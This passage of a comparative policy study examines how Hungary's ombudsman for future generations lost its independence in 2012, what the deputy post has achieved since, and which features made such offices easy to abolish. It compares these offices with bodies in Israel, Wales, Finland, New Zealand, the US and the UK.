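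The dismissals of January 2012 are the best evidence that somebody wanted to weaken Fülöp's office specifically. Szabó had predicted a turnover of 15 to 20 per cent across the organisation, but Fülöp's office lost 14 of its 31 to about 40 staff, or between a third and nearly a half. If Kállai's staff shrank by a similar proportion, the cuts probably just reflected Szabó's preference for generalists; otherwise, they look more like hostility to the green office. But Szabó made these cuts after the merger, so they are weak evidence of why the government had decided on it.

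Fülöp explained the resistance he met in less political terms. He told Fodor that his staff worked across disciplines and started from the problem, and that bureaucrats could "smell" that they were aliens. The closing account of his office's work, by JNO (the initials of the ombudsman's Hungarian title), did not allege revenge either. It described reorganisation as a natural part of how a state works and said the country would miss the office. People writing at public expense may have felt obliged to be polite, but Fülöp had left office by the time he spoke to Fodor.

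On balance, the wider plan explains the merger better than retaliation against Fülöp does, because it also accounts for Kállai's demotion and the changes to the courts. Fülöp's record may have mattered more afterwards, when members refused his office a minimum staff and Szabó decided whom to keep.

### The commissioner whom EU law protected

Parliament elected the data-protection commissioner to a six-year term in September 2008. In 2011 he proposed his own plan for reforming data protection, but the Fundamental Law instead moved his work to a new administrative authority and ended his term on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. In April 2011 the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) and three international groups had warned in *Proposed constitution is serious threat to right to information* (2011) that the change would seriously weaken the public's right to information.

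Fülöp could stay on as a deputy, but the data-protection commissioner got no new post. Péterfalvi was appointed to head the new data-protection authority for nine years.

Unlike Fülöp's office, his was covered by a European Union law, a 1995 directive that required every member state to have a data-protection authority that acted "with complete independence". The European Commission opened proceedings against Hungary within weeks of his removal and later took the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

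The court ruled against Hungary on 8 April 2014, in case C-288/12. It accepted that a country may reorganise its data-protection authority, but held that the country must let the person in office finish the term unless the law's grounds for removal apply. If a government could end a term whenever it changed the structure, an official who feared losing the post might start trying to please the government before any reform.

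That reasoning would apply equally to an ombudsman for future generations. A government that wanted a single rights office could have passed the law in 2011 and waited for Fülöp's term to end in May 2014. But no EU rule required Hungary to have such an ombudsman, let alone an independent one, so the European Commission had no similar case to bring on his behalf.

Even the data-protection commissioner won his case only when his original term had less than six months left. He received compensation but did not return to office, and Péterfalvi's authority remained in place. The ruling mainly benefited later heads of data-protection authorities, in Hungary and elsewhere, because it showed governments that they could not use a reorganisation to cut a term short.

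Hungary had a rule of its own that covered Fülöp's field, the 1994 judgment that Jávor cited in committee, but the level of protection it required the state to maintain was open to argument. The Court of Justice had a simpler question, because the data-protection commissioner had a fixed term and Hungary removed him before it ended.

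## How much did the Hungarian office lose?

The ombudsman for future generations lost the power to act alone. Since January 2012 the ombudsman has been a deputy who must ask the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights to open an investigation or to challenge a law in the Constitutional Court. The post also lost the power to take polluters to court, along with most of its staff. But its remit became wider, and the new constitution mentions future generations several times. The Constitutional Court has since relied on that text to strike down laws on land, water, forests and climate, often with the deputy's help.

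### Before and after the merger

| Matter | Until December 2011 | Since January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The right to a healthy environment | The interests of future generations |
| Opening an investigation | The ombudsman | The Commissioner; the deputy may propose one and take part |
| Issuing a finding | The ombudsman alone | The Commissioner and deputy, in a joint report |
| Going to the Constitutional Court | The ombudsman | The Commissioner, whom the deputy may ask to do so |
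| Acting against a polluter | The ombudsman could call on it to stop, then go to court | No such power |
| Choosing a candidate | The president | The Commissioner |
| Election | Two thirds of parliament, for six years | The same |
| Staff | 35 at the end of 2008 | Four after the merger, by one account; more later |
| Budget | About 259 million forints in 2010 | Part of the Commissioner's budget |
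| Title | Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | Deputy Commissioner, who may use the title "Ombudsman for Future Generations" |

Krajnyák (2023) takes a favourable view of the new post in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman*, but she counts the power to act against polluters among the strongest that Fülöp had. She says he seldom used it, partly because critics thought he would be doing the environmental authorities' work for them. The power may have mattered even when he didn't use it, since a company that knows the ombudsman can sue has more reason to answer his letters. The deputy can still initiate intervention in administrative court cases about the environment, according to the Commissioner's office (AJBH, *The Role of the Ombudsman*). That could help residents challenging a permit, but it does not replace a lawsuit against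 the polluter.

The office gained a wider remit, but its work has changed little in practice. Debisso and Szabó point out that the deputy may in principle take up education, health care or the national debt, which Fülöp could address only by arguing that they affected the environment. The 13 joint reports of 2020 still dealt mainly with noise, waste, air quality and environmental damage. Debisso and Szabó think the office needs to become better established before it can use its full remit.

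The deputy's new title in the law is *szószóló*, which means a spokesperson or advocate, but the official English translation uses the more impressive "ombudsman". Debisso and Szabó cite the title as a sign that the deputy can act independently, but it is weak evidence because the same law reserves investigations for the Commissioner.

Parliament's role in electing the deputy gives him better protection. Under the Hungarian Parliament's *The Ombudsman Act* (2011), the Commissioner is the deputy's employer in most respects but cannot appoint or dismiss him. The Commissioner must also propose a candidate at least 45 days before a deputy's term ends, and another within 30 days if parliament rejects the first. These deadlines are firmer than Israel's law, which had required the Speaker to act only "if at all possible", but a Commissioner who missed one could still nominate a candidate.

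The staff figures are hard to compare. Four people is a tiny office for a country of nearly ten million, but the Commissioner's central staff also handled environmental cases. Krajnyák writes that the deputies later got their own secretariat and more employees, and that a 2013 amendment widened their powers. She does not say how many people now work for the deputy for future generations.

### Act or explain

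The deputy's main defence against an unhelpful Commissioner is a rule in section 3 of the Act. If the deputy proposes an investigation or a petition to the Constitutional Court, the Commissioner must either go ahead or explain the refusal to parliament in the annual report.

Suppose the deputy asks in March for an investigation into a new quarry above a town's wells, and the Commissioner refuses. Parliament might not see the reasons until the following year, when the quarry could already be operating. The deputy can warn the public in the meantime but cannot overrule the refusal. The rule covers only those two kinds of request, so if the deputy asks for comment on a bill, the Commissioner can decline without giving parliament a reason.

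Debisso and Szabó write that the Commissioner had never rejected an investigation that the deputy proposed, and they credit an excellent working relationship. Nine years without a refusal suggests that the rule, or the relationship, worked well. But Marcel Szabó was himself one of the deputies, and they do not say how many investigations the deputies proposed. A deputy could also have avoided refusals by proposing only what the Commissioner was likely to accept. Debisso and Szabó make no similar claim about petitions to the Constitutional Court.

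One earlier petition shows what can happen when the Commissioner does not share the deputy's view. While he was still independent, Fülöp asked the Constitutional Court to review the abolition of the old ombudsman system. On 1 January 2012 the Commissioner, Máté Szabó, became the legal successor to Fülöp's office and so took over the case. Krajnyák reports that the Commissioner did not intend to continue it, and the court rejected the petition that June. Fülöp's resignation took effect about ten weeks later. The act-or-explain rule probably did not help him, because he had filed the petition as an ombudsman rather than proposing it as a deputy.

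### Marcel Szabó's early warnings

Marcel Szabó, whom parliament elected as deputy in October 2012, relied mainly on publicity. The deputy can issue a public statement before anyone has broken the law, while the Commissioner usually has to wait until an authority has done something wrong. In 2013, for example, Budapest's city government planned a mobile flood barrier along a forested stretch of the Danube. Szabó argued publicly, with support from environmental groups, that other methods would protect the area better and without felling the trees.

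That summer he also worked with the Commissioner on a case in Ózd, a poor town in northern Hungary, where the council had shut off public standpipes because some families owed money. They said in a joint report that nobody should lose access to a minimum amount of drinking water because they cannot pay. Debisso and Szabó use this case to support the merger, arguing that one office could defend both the families who needed water immediately and the people who would depend on the same supply later. But two independent ombudsmen could also have written a joint report.

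Some of his proposals had modest results. In 2015 he asked the government to save one of the last habitats of a mole-rat species with about 400 animals left in the wild, and the national park directorate proposed protecting the species' largest Hungarian site. In 2016 he suggested planting a native tree for every child born in Hungary. Parliament rejected the idea, but in 2020 the government announced that it would plant ten trees for each baby. How much he influenced that decision is unclear.

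Szabó also started an international network of institutions for future generations at a conference in Budapest in 2014. In 2016 he left before the end of his term to become a judge on the Constitutional Court.

### Land, water and forests

The deputies had their greatest success in that court. Most of it rested on Article P of the Fundamental Law, which makes natural resources and cultural assets "the common heritage of the nation" and obliges the state and everyone else to preserve them for future generations.

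Szabó's main contribution as deputy came in a case about national parks. Parliament had passed a law that would let state bodies with other priorities take over management of protected land from the park directorates. In December 2014 he published a statement arguing that the directorates were best placed to meet the state's duty under Article P. The court annulled the relevant clauses in 2015, before the law took effect, and referred to his statement. It also said that changing the institutions responsible for nature conservation could in itself lower the level of protection. Fülöp had made a similar argument in 2010 against merging his own office.

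Gyula Bándi, an environmental lawyer, became deputy in 2017. That year members of parliament challenged a law on selling land in Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected sites. For the first time, the court asked the deputy for a detailed opinion, which he submitted jointly with the Commissioner. The court then ruled that the state could not sell such land without a law guaranteeing its preservation.

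The groundwater case followed in 2018. Parliament had voted to let people drill wells and use groundwater without limit, and the president sent the law to the court instead of signing it. His petition and the judgment both cited Bándi's arguments. The court found the law unconstitutional and held that the precautionary principle binds the legislature, which means lawmakers must guard against serious environmental harm even when scientists are not certain it will happen.

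In the forest case, Bándi had to start the proceedings himself. A 2017 bill put more weight on the economic use of forests, and he told several parliamentary committees that it was unconstitutional. Parliament passed it anyway. At his request, the Commissioner took the law to court, and in July 2020 the court annulled several of its provisions. It described the state as a trustee that must look after natural assets for later generations, even against the economic interests of people alive today. This is the best evidence that a deputy can still make a difference, though the judgment came about three years after the law.

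### The climate ruling of 2025

In a decision published on 30 June 2025, the court annulled section 3(1) of Hungary's 2020 climate law, which set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. The court agreed with Bándi, whose opinion it had requested, that Article P must cover the climate, because nobody can preserve forests, water or farmland for future generations without a stable climate.

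In his statement on the ruling, *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye az Alkotmánybíróság klímatörvénnyel kapcsolatos 5/2025. (VI. 30.)* (AJBH), Bándi pointed out a new element in the court's reasoning. The older ban on weakening environmental protection only required parliament to keep its existing rules, but the precautionary principle can require it to tighten them as scientific knowledge improves. A law that was adequate when passed may therefore become unconstitutional without being amended. The court also found that the climate law had no provisions on adapting to climate change or absorbing carbon dioxide, and that parliament had to add them.

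A court victory may not settle much. In the same statement, five years after winning the forest case, Bándi again objected to a forest law. Parliament had just turned some emergency decrees, issued because of the war in Ukraine, into an ordinary statute, and some of its provisions allowed more clear-felling of forests. Bándi said these provisions conflicted with the new ruling. He also complained that Hungary still lacked the sustainable-development strategy that should have applied from 2025.

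### The deputy or the constitution?

The court might have reached most of these decisions without a deputy. Other people brought the cases on Natura 2000 land and groundwater, and the Academy of Sciences and many environmental groups supported the president's petition about wells. The court had also already ruled against reducing environmental protection in 1994, before either Article P or the ombudsman existed.

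The deputy's greatest influence was probably on which cases reached the court. Hungarians had lost their general right to ask for the review of a law, and the Commissioner was one of the few people who could still request one. Opposition members could also apply, but only if they made up a quarter of parliament. In the forest case, Bándi supplied the argument and the Commissioner took it to the court.

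Bándi's opinions may also have affected how far the judges went. Krajnyák notes that Fülöp had asked for the new constitution to include the principles of precaution and prevention, but parliament left them out. The court later read them into Article P, after Bándi had raised them in his opinion on groundwater. Krajnyák concludes that the deputy has a significant impact on the court's decisions. That seems right about the court's reasoning, but it is harder to show that the deputy changed the results.

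Marcel Szabó had spent four years as deputy developing this reading of Article P, and he had joined the court by the time it ruled on Natura 2000 land, wells and forests. The judges may have been receptive to Bándi's arguments partly because Szabó had held the same job.

The old independent office also deserves some credit for the constitution's wording. Fülöp had proposed mentioning future generations in the preamble and alongside the right to a healthy environment. Parliament mentioned them in the preamble, in Article P and in an article on managing state property. Krajnyák calls Fülöp's proposal "undoubtedly successful", although politicians in the governing parties wanted similar clauses.

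Outside the court, the deputy's results were closer to those of an ordinary adviser. In 2019 Bándi proposed a reform of the rules on environmental damage, including public funds for cleaning up when the polluter is unknown or cannot pay. Several ministries and the Prosecutor General's Office contributed to the proposal, but parliament had not adopted it by the time Krajnyák wrote in 2023. Parliament did move a 2020 bill on irrigation wells closer to his position before passing it. He also persuaded the Commissioner to challenge a town's building rules near Lake Balaton, and the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, annulled some of them.

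### A superior whose independence was in doubt

All this depended on Commissioners who were willing to help. In 2022 the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, which grades such bodies on their independence and effectiveness, lowered the Commissioner's office from A to B. Institutions with a B grade cannot vote in the alliance. Its accreditation committee had recommended the change in June 2021 and given the office time to respond. The committee thought the office had not dealt effectively with several politically sensitive issues, including the treatment of refugees and ethnic minorities, media pluralism and the independence of judges.

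Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian Ombudsman demoted by his foreign colleagues* quotes the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group, as saying the decision reflected a "deplorable but real situation". The group also blamed the state for reducing citizens' means of legal protection in recent years.

The downgrade was not a judgement on the deputy's environmental work. Two of the alliance's own publications from 2021 had cited Bándi's review of Hungary's progress on the United Nations' development goals. A Commissioner may well avoid a quarrel over refugees and still support a case about forests, which carries less political risk for him. The danger for the deputy is that a future environmental dispute will be as sensitive as the issues the office had avoided.

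The Commissioner could remove a deputy's work from the office's website, as happened in November 2025 to the other deputy, Erzsébet Szalayné Sándor, who was responsible for national minorities. Shortly before her term ended, she published several documents on minority rights, including one warning that a new law on protecting "local identity" could let councils keep Roma people from moving into their areas. The Commissioner's office took the documents down. Népszava's *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* (2026) reports that the new Commissioner, Imre Juhász, called the documents unlawful because they did not meet the office's internal requirements.

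Act CXI gives each deputy the task of warning the public about dangers to the people they represent. The Commissioner's office, AJBH, says deputies issue policy statements after professional consultation with the Commissioner. If internal rules can make a deputy's warning invalid, the Commissioner has some control over a power parliament gave to the deputy. In 2011, András Schiffer proposed an amendment to address this weakness by requiring the deputies' consent to such rules, but it failed.

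In June 2026 Juhász published his own report, which reached much the same conclusion about the local-identity law. By then councils had passed more than 200 exclusionary decrees. An expert at TASZ said that for half a year nobody had been able to cite the ombudsman's position against the decrees. Juhász recommended that ministers act but did not go to the Constitutional Court.

Bándi does not seem to have had the same trouble, and his criticism of the clear-felling rules appeared under the office's name. But he has the same legal position as Szalayné Sándor, so the law protects him no better. Krajnyák's favourable assessment is compatible with the critics' doubts, because the post has had real influence under cooperative Commissioners but the law gives the deputy little protection under a hostile one.

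### After the election of April 2026

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority on 12 April 2026, ending 16 years of Fidesz government. Tisza can now change the constitution as freely as Fidesz did in 2011, and it plans to write a new one.

On election night Magyar called on eight senior officials, including the president and the heads of the Constitutional Court and the State Audit Office, to resign by 31 May. The Helsinki Committee's list of the eight, in a June briefing (Magyar Helsinki Bizottság, 2026), does not include the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. None had resigned by the deadline.

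The government then proposed a 17th amendment to the Fundamental Law. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Hungary*, called the changes rushed and said that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards. In August the court dismissed challenges to the amendment. The constitutional lawyer Zoltán Lomnici told Gábor (2026), in *Megszólalt az alkotmányjogász*, that the court had dismissed them for lack of jurisdiction and had not ruled on the amendment's content. If a future amendment abolished the deputy's post, the court probably could not stop that either.

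By 11 August Hungary had a new president, András Baka, the former head of the Supreme Court who lost that post under Fidesz. In his first speech, he said that Hungarians could not build the new country on revenge (Bódog 2026, *Baka András*). In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that a new political majority must not become the new owner of the state (Jelinek 2026, *Baka*).

Baka's views matter here because the president nominates the Commissioner, who in turn nominates the deputies. He may have to wait to use that power, since Juhász would stay in office until 2031 if he serves a full six-year term. Baka's predecessor, Tamás Sulyok, nominated Juhász in July 2025, according to the minutes of a parliamentary committee (Országgyűlés). Juhász replaced Ákos Kozma, who had become a constitutional judge. Juhász had also been a constitutional judge, according to Sándor Palace's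 *Head of State nominates new ombudsman*.

Bándi was still deputy on 5 December 2025, when he issued a statement about the soil in Hungarian cities (AJBH, *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye a talaj világnapja alkalmából*, 2025). His first term would have ended in 2023, so he must be serving a second and, by law, final term, which should last until 2029.

The new government does not appear to have proposed an independent ombudsman for future generations. It has created a separate ministry for the living environment, and 120 organisations wrote to Magyar on 15 May to welcome it. Their letter, which Magyar Természetvédők Szövetsége published, asked him to put one ministry clearly in charge of climate policy but did not mention restoring the ombudsman. Protect the Future, which had campaigned for the original post, signed the letter.

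TASZ did not ask for it either. Attila Szabó's (2026) list of demands on environmental decisions, *Átlátható döntések, részvételiség, társadalmi egyeztetés*, called for faster court hearings, earlier orders to stop damaging projects and a wider right for environmental groups to sue. These changes would let citizens do some of what Fülöp used to do for them, but they would help most where a group already knows about a project and has the money to fight it.

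A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences (MTA), of which Bándi is a member, has come closest to making a proposal. In MTA's *Fenntartható Magyarország* (2026), the committee says that an independent ombudsman for future generations could further safeguard long-term interests. In its more cautious formal recommendation, it calls for the ombudsman to have suitable powers, either separately or within the present system. Even within the present system, this would change the deputy's position considerably, because the ombudsman would have powers of his own.

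## Which features made these offices easy to remove?

Both offices were easy to remove because the people who wanted them gone did not need anyone else's consent. In Israel one Speaker could leave the post empty, and in Hungary one party alliance had enough votes to rewrite every rule that protected the ombudsman. Other apparent weaknesses, such as a wide remit or overlap with other bodies, also appear in offices that have lasted for decades. Strong powers were probably not decisive either, since governments have also closed advisory bodies that could not compel anyone to act.

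### Five offices for comparison

| Office | Legal basis | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand: Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment | Environment Act 1986 | Investigates, demands information and reports to parliament, but cannot give orders | Has outlived at least five changes of government |
| Finland: Committee for the Future | Parliament's own rules; set up in 1993, permanent since 2000 | Replies to the government's report on the future; rarely handles bills | Still a standing committee |
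| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | Act of 2015 | Advises public bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations | Still in post after the election of May 2026 |
| United States: Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Act of 1972 | Wrote studies for committees of Congress | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |
| United Kingdom: Sustainable Development Commission | None; ministers set it up in 2000 | Advised ministers and monitored their progress | Ministers withdrew its funding, and it closed in 2011 |

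The Welsh office has the most in common with the Israeli and Hungarian ones. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament (the Senedd), that Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years after consulting a Senedd committee. The commissioner monitors 55 public bodies, including councils, health boards and the ministers. These bodies must set long-term objectives and report on them every year. If the commissioner reviews a body and makes recommendations, the body must take all reasonable steps to follow them.

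*Building Our Common Future* (Dirth and Kormann da Silva, 2022) lists the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding, but the Act lets a public body decline one if it has a good reason.

### How often governments close public bodies

Political scientist Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study is weak evidence for the common belief that public bodies last for ever. It found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had closed, but its sample included only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 was therefore not counted.

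Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by using the US government's official manual to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62 per cent, but it is 59 per cent, as The Wilson Quarterly states in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, its summary of the article. For Britain, Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, traced 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, and counted 420 closures.

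Both studies use a Cox model, a statistical method that compares the yearly risk of closure among open bodies with different features. Small differences in that risk add up. At 2 per cent a year, about 67 of every 100 bodies would still be open after 20 years, compared with about 44 at 4 per cent.

Greasley and Hanretty count mergers as closures, because a new body has to earn its reputation again. Lewis counts an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all change, but not if it is only renamed or is transferred whole. The Hungarian merger would probably count as a closure under either definition, even though a deputy carried on some of the work.

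### Weak legal protection

Legal protection was not decisive. Neither office survived, although changing the law behind Hungary's required a two-thirds majority and changing the law behind Israel's did not. Existing bodies elsewhere also lack this protection. New Zealand and Wales can each repeal their commissioner's law by a simple majority, and Finland's committee depends only on parliament's rules of procedure.

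Having any basis in law seems to make an office harder to remove. Lewis found that American agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by the president or a department. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had no basis in statute, so ministers could close it without a vote in parliament.

A later article, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004), examined other kinds of protection in nearly the same set of agencies. Agencies outside the president's normal budget review had an estimated 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for the rest. Agencies whose heads served fixed terms had a 35 per cent chance, compared with 25 per cent for others, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Agencies that had to appoint people from both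 parties were more than twice as likely as others to last fifty years.

All these rules protect an agency from the president, so they did not save the OTA from Congress. The OTA had a statute, a governing board split evenly between the parties and a budget that the president did not review. But it depended on Congress for its money, and in 1995 a new majority stopped funding it, without ever repealing the 1972 Act. Israel's commission ended in much the same way, except that the Speaker left the commissioner's post vacant instead of cutting off the budget.

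The number of votes needed for repeal therefore mattered less than whether the office could continue without a new decision. The Israeli office needed a new appointment every five years, and the OTA needed its funding approved every year. Finland's committee is safer in this respect because the parties fill its seats with ordinary members of parliament after each election, as they do for every other committee. Somebody would have to propose a rule change to abolish it.

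The Welsh office has the same weakness as Israel's had. The Welsh Act requires ministers to appoint a commissioner, but Israel's law also required the Speaker to appoint one.

### Dependence on one party or patron

Israel's office lapsed in 2006, the same year it lost its sponsor when Yosef Lapid's party, Shinui, disappeared from the Knesset. The loss of a sponsor may explain the end of Israel's office, but it does not explain what happened in Hungary. All five parties in Hungary's parliament supported the ombudsman in 2007, including Fidesz, which demoted him four years later. The ombudsman lost an ally when László Sólyom left the presidency, but Sólyom could not have blocked a two-thirds majority.

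American agencies are more likely to be closed when their opponents gain power. Lewis found that the risk of closure rose by about 67 per cent under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. It was highest when an agency had begun under one party's full control and the other party then took full control. Lewis puts that increase at 236 per cent, but the coefficients in his table imply that the risk rose to nearly five times its original level, because the effects in this kind of model multiply.

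Greasley and Hanretty expected an even stronger effect in Britain, because a new government with a majority in parliament faces few obstacles. But they found that the political distance between a government and the one that had created a body had almost no effect on whether the body was closed. More right-wing governments did close more bodies, regardless of which government had created them, at least when public debt was at average levels.

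They suggest that parties may leave public bodies alone for fear that their rivals will retaliate, or because the bodies have adapted enough to new ministers. An ombudsman who survived by adapting in this way would be of little use.

Wales faced its first real test of this kind in May 2026, when Plaid Cymru, which favours Welsh independence, took office. Labour had led every Welsh government since 1999, including the one that passed the 2015 Act. *What has Plaid Cymru achieved for the environment* (Buckland-Jones, 2026) reviewed the new government's first 100 days. The commissioner, Derek Walker, kept his post. On 19 May, *New Welsh Government urged to focus on long-term action over quick wins* (Gregory, 2026) reported his appeal to the new ministers.

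By October, Walker was openly criticising ministers. Before an announcement about the M4 motorway, he urged the government not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). An earlier government had rejected a relief road around Newport. The change of party had evidently not silenced him, though five months is too short to tell whether ministers will tolerate him for long.

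A victory for Reform UK, Plaid's main rival, would have been a harder test. *The Senedd Manifestos* (Groves, 2026) lists Reform's plans to build the M4 relief road, cut the civil service by a tenth and abolish "tokenistic" ministerial posts such as the one for climate change, but mentions no plan for the commissioner. However, in *Y Cyfarfod Llawn*, the Senedd's record of its debates, a member said that Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, had talked of scrapping "quangos" when asked about the Welsh Language Commissioner. "Quangos" is a dismissive word for public bodies outside the ministries, and it could easily cover Walker's office too.

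### Powers that annoyed the people who could repeal them

Shoham's powers do not seem to have caused the repeal. In 2010 he offered to give up the power to delay bills, but Yariv Levin, who objected to the commissioner's opinions themselves, went ahead with the repeal.

An office that only gives advice can still make enemies. Lewis cites the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research agency in the US agriculture department. Its forecasts of cotton prices annoyed members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community, which touched on race, annoyed southern conservatives. The Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953, closed the bureau and moved its work to two other agencies. The OTA also could only advise, but some Republicans had resented its studies since the 1980s, when it doubted that a planned defence against nuclear missiles would work.

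Annoyance doesn't explain the Hungarian merger well, because the same law demoted the minorities ombudsman too.

An office is probably easier to remove when it criticises the people who can abolish it. Shoham commented on the bills of legislators who could repeal the law that created his office. New Zealand's commissioner mostly criticises ministries and councils, and reports to a parliament whose members can use the findings to question ministers. The commissioner therefore has some allies among the people who decide the office's future. This arrangement would protect an office much less in a parliament like Hungary's after 2010, where the government's supporters held two thirds of the seats.

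Finland's committee avoids Levin's objection because it consists of elected members, so nobody can complain that an appointed expert is telling them what to think. But these members all need to win the next election, and a commissioner is supposed to be free from that pressure.

### No organised group to defend them

Both offices had living supporters, but the campaigners who lobbied Levin and Fidesz won small concessions at best. Fülöp had helped hundreds of people who complained to him about noise, smoke or building plans, but most had only one dispute and no reason to organise.

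Greasley and Hanretty offer some evidence that the kind of beneficiary matters. They sorted British bodies by their main purpose:

- Regulation, such as setting rules for energy companies.
- Fair decisions, such as awarding grants to the arts without political favour.
- Expert advice, such as assessing the safety of nuclear weapons work.
- Representation, such as speaking for the consumers in a particular market.

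In any given year, regulators were about half as likely to close as bodies that represented groups. Expert bodies were about a quarter less likely to close than representative ones, but that difference might be due to chance. A future-generations commissioner both represents a group and gives expert advice, which are the two purposes that protect a body least.

According to the paper, regulators have an advantage over these offices because abolishing a regulator damages a government's credibility with investors. An investor who builds a power station needs to trust that the rules will stay roughly the same for decades. If ministers abolish the regulator, the investor may invest elsewhere, and ministers will notice quite soon.

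The Food Standards Agency shows how quickly harm can appear after an office is weakened. Britain set up the agency in 2000 after a decade of food scares. In 2010, newspapers reported that the new government was considering abolishing it. The agency survived but lost its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was what sellers said it was. Investigators then found horse meat in meals sold as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

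Nothing similar happened after Israel's post fell vacant. Any harm from the missing advice might take decades to appear, and few people would then connect it with the vacancy. An office like this probably needs living people who would miss it immediately. In Wales, the 55 public bodies covered by the Act include such people, since some of these bodies rely on the commissioner for help with their legal duties. Councillors told the Senedd committee reviewing the Act that support from the commissioner's office had been useful, although few members of the public knew about the Act.

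### A remit too wide to show results

Israel's law covered twelve fields, and even friendly members of the Knesset had trouble saying what the office had achieved. Hungary's ombudsman had a much narrower subject, but this did not protect him.

A wide remit has not ended the Welsh or Finnish bodies either. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has chapters on climate, health, the Welsh language, the economy, food and artificial intelligence. Like Shoham, Walker has difficulty proving results. In the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), he blames the lack of a common framework. Each public body sets its own objectives and timetable, which he thought made it impossible to assess progress.

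The Welsh committee found the commissioner's value for money hard to assess but still agreed on the whole that it was good. Its members asked the next government to strengthen the office, whereas in Israel similar uncertainty about results helped opponents who already disliked the commissioner there. A wide remit may therefore make an office harder to defend without creating opposition to it.

### Overlap with other bodies

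Someone who wants to close an office can usually find another that does similar work. Levin could point to the Knesset's research centre, and the Hungarian government could point out that the general ombudsman had once handled environmental rights. The OTA's critics said Congress already had a research service and an auditor. British ministers said departments would take responsibility for sustainable development themselves.

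But surviving offices also overlap with other bodies. New Zealand's Environment Act created an environment ministry alongside the commissioner. In Wales, the commissioner and the Auditor General both examine how public bodies carry out the 2015 Act. The Auditor General told the Senedd committee that nobody would design the duties that way from scratch. The two offices dealt with the overlap by signing an agreement on who does what.

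Overlap makes an office easier to close because other bodies can do its work. Lewis notes that when an American agency closes, other agencies nearly always take over its functions. A minister can then say that nothing important has been lost. The right to criticise is the part most likely to be lost in such a transfer, and Israel's research centre never received it.

### A general reorganisation

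Three of the four offices that closed or lost their independence did so soon after a new majority promised to cut or reorganise the state. Fidesz merged Hungary's ombudsmen after winning in 2010. Republicans took Congress in the 1994 election on a promise to cut government, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed the next year. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission lost its funding after the change of government in 2010. Israel is the exception, because the Speaker proposed reorganising only the commissioner's office.

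The British government reviewed 901 public bodies in 2010. A body was supposed to survive only if it performed a technical function, distributed public money impartially or established facts independently of politicians. The Sustainable Development Commission could reasonably claim to pass the third test, because it published its own checks on the government's progress.

A parliamentary committee found that departments had applied the tests inconsistently and in some cases perhaps not at all. O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, therefore looked for other explanations for why ministers kept some bodies and not others. He analysed 618 of the bodies using logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome.

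Advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely to survive than other public bodies. A body's age also affected its survival, but which party had created it did not. Advisory bodies rarely have their own budgets, so ministers can easily reduce the number of public bodies by closing them, even if this saves little money.

O'Leary's model leaves much unexplained. It correctly predicted the fate of 70.7 per cent of bodies, compared with 62.6 per cent for simply guessing that every body was kept. He also counted most mergers as survival, so Fülöp's office would have counted as surviving. The Sustainable Development Commission does not quite fit his pattern, because in 2009 it had moved from the advisory class to the executive class, which usually fares better.

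An office's own record may hardly matter in a reorganisation on this scale, as Hungary's merger also suggests. A good record helps an office more when opponents have to justify closing that particular office, as they did in Israel.

### Do strong powers shorten an office's life?

Judging by these histories, it seems risky either to give a commissioner strong powers or to withhold them. A commissioner who can delay bills or take polluters to court will make enemies who may abolish the office, but without such powers the commissioner may achieve so little that nobody thinks the office worth keeping.

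Wales is now debating the second danger. The Senedd committee heard repeated complaints that the 2015 Act lacked enforcement power. Several groups said that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision, and Food Sense Wales pointed to failed attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets. The committee warned that this perceived weakness could damage public trust, and it asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal cases.

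The Welsh NHS Confederation and others preferred the present approach because they feared that the threat of lawsuits would make public bodies focus on complying with the rules and stop cooperating. Walker also wanted to keep the Act's emphasis on encouragement, whatever means of enforcement the Senedd chose.

Courts might already be able to enforce parts of the Act, according to Caer Smyth, a legal academic who gave evidence. But the duties she mentioned are mostly procedural. A judge could perhaps find that a council had failed to consider a new road's long-term effects. If the council then considered them and built the road anyway, the Act would probably offer no further remedy.

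British evidence gives little support to the idea that having more powers shortens an office's life. Greasley and Hanretty found that executive bodies and non-ministerial departments had about a 46 per cent lower risk of closing in a given year than advisory bodies. Regulators, which have the most power to antagonise people, were among the least likely to close.

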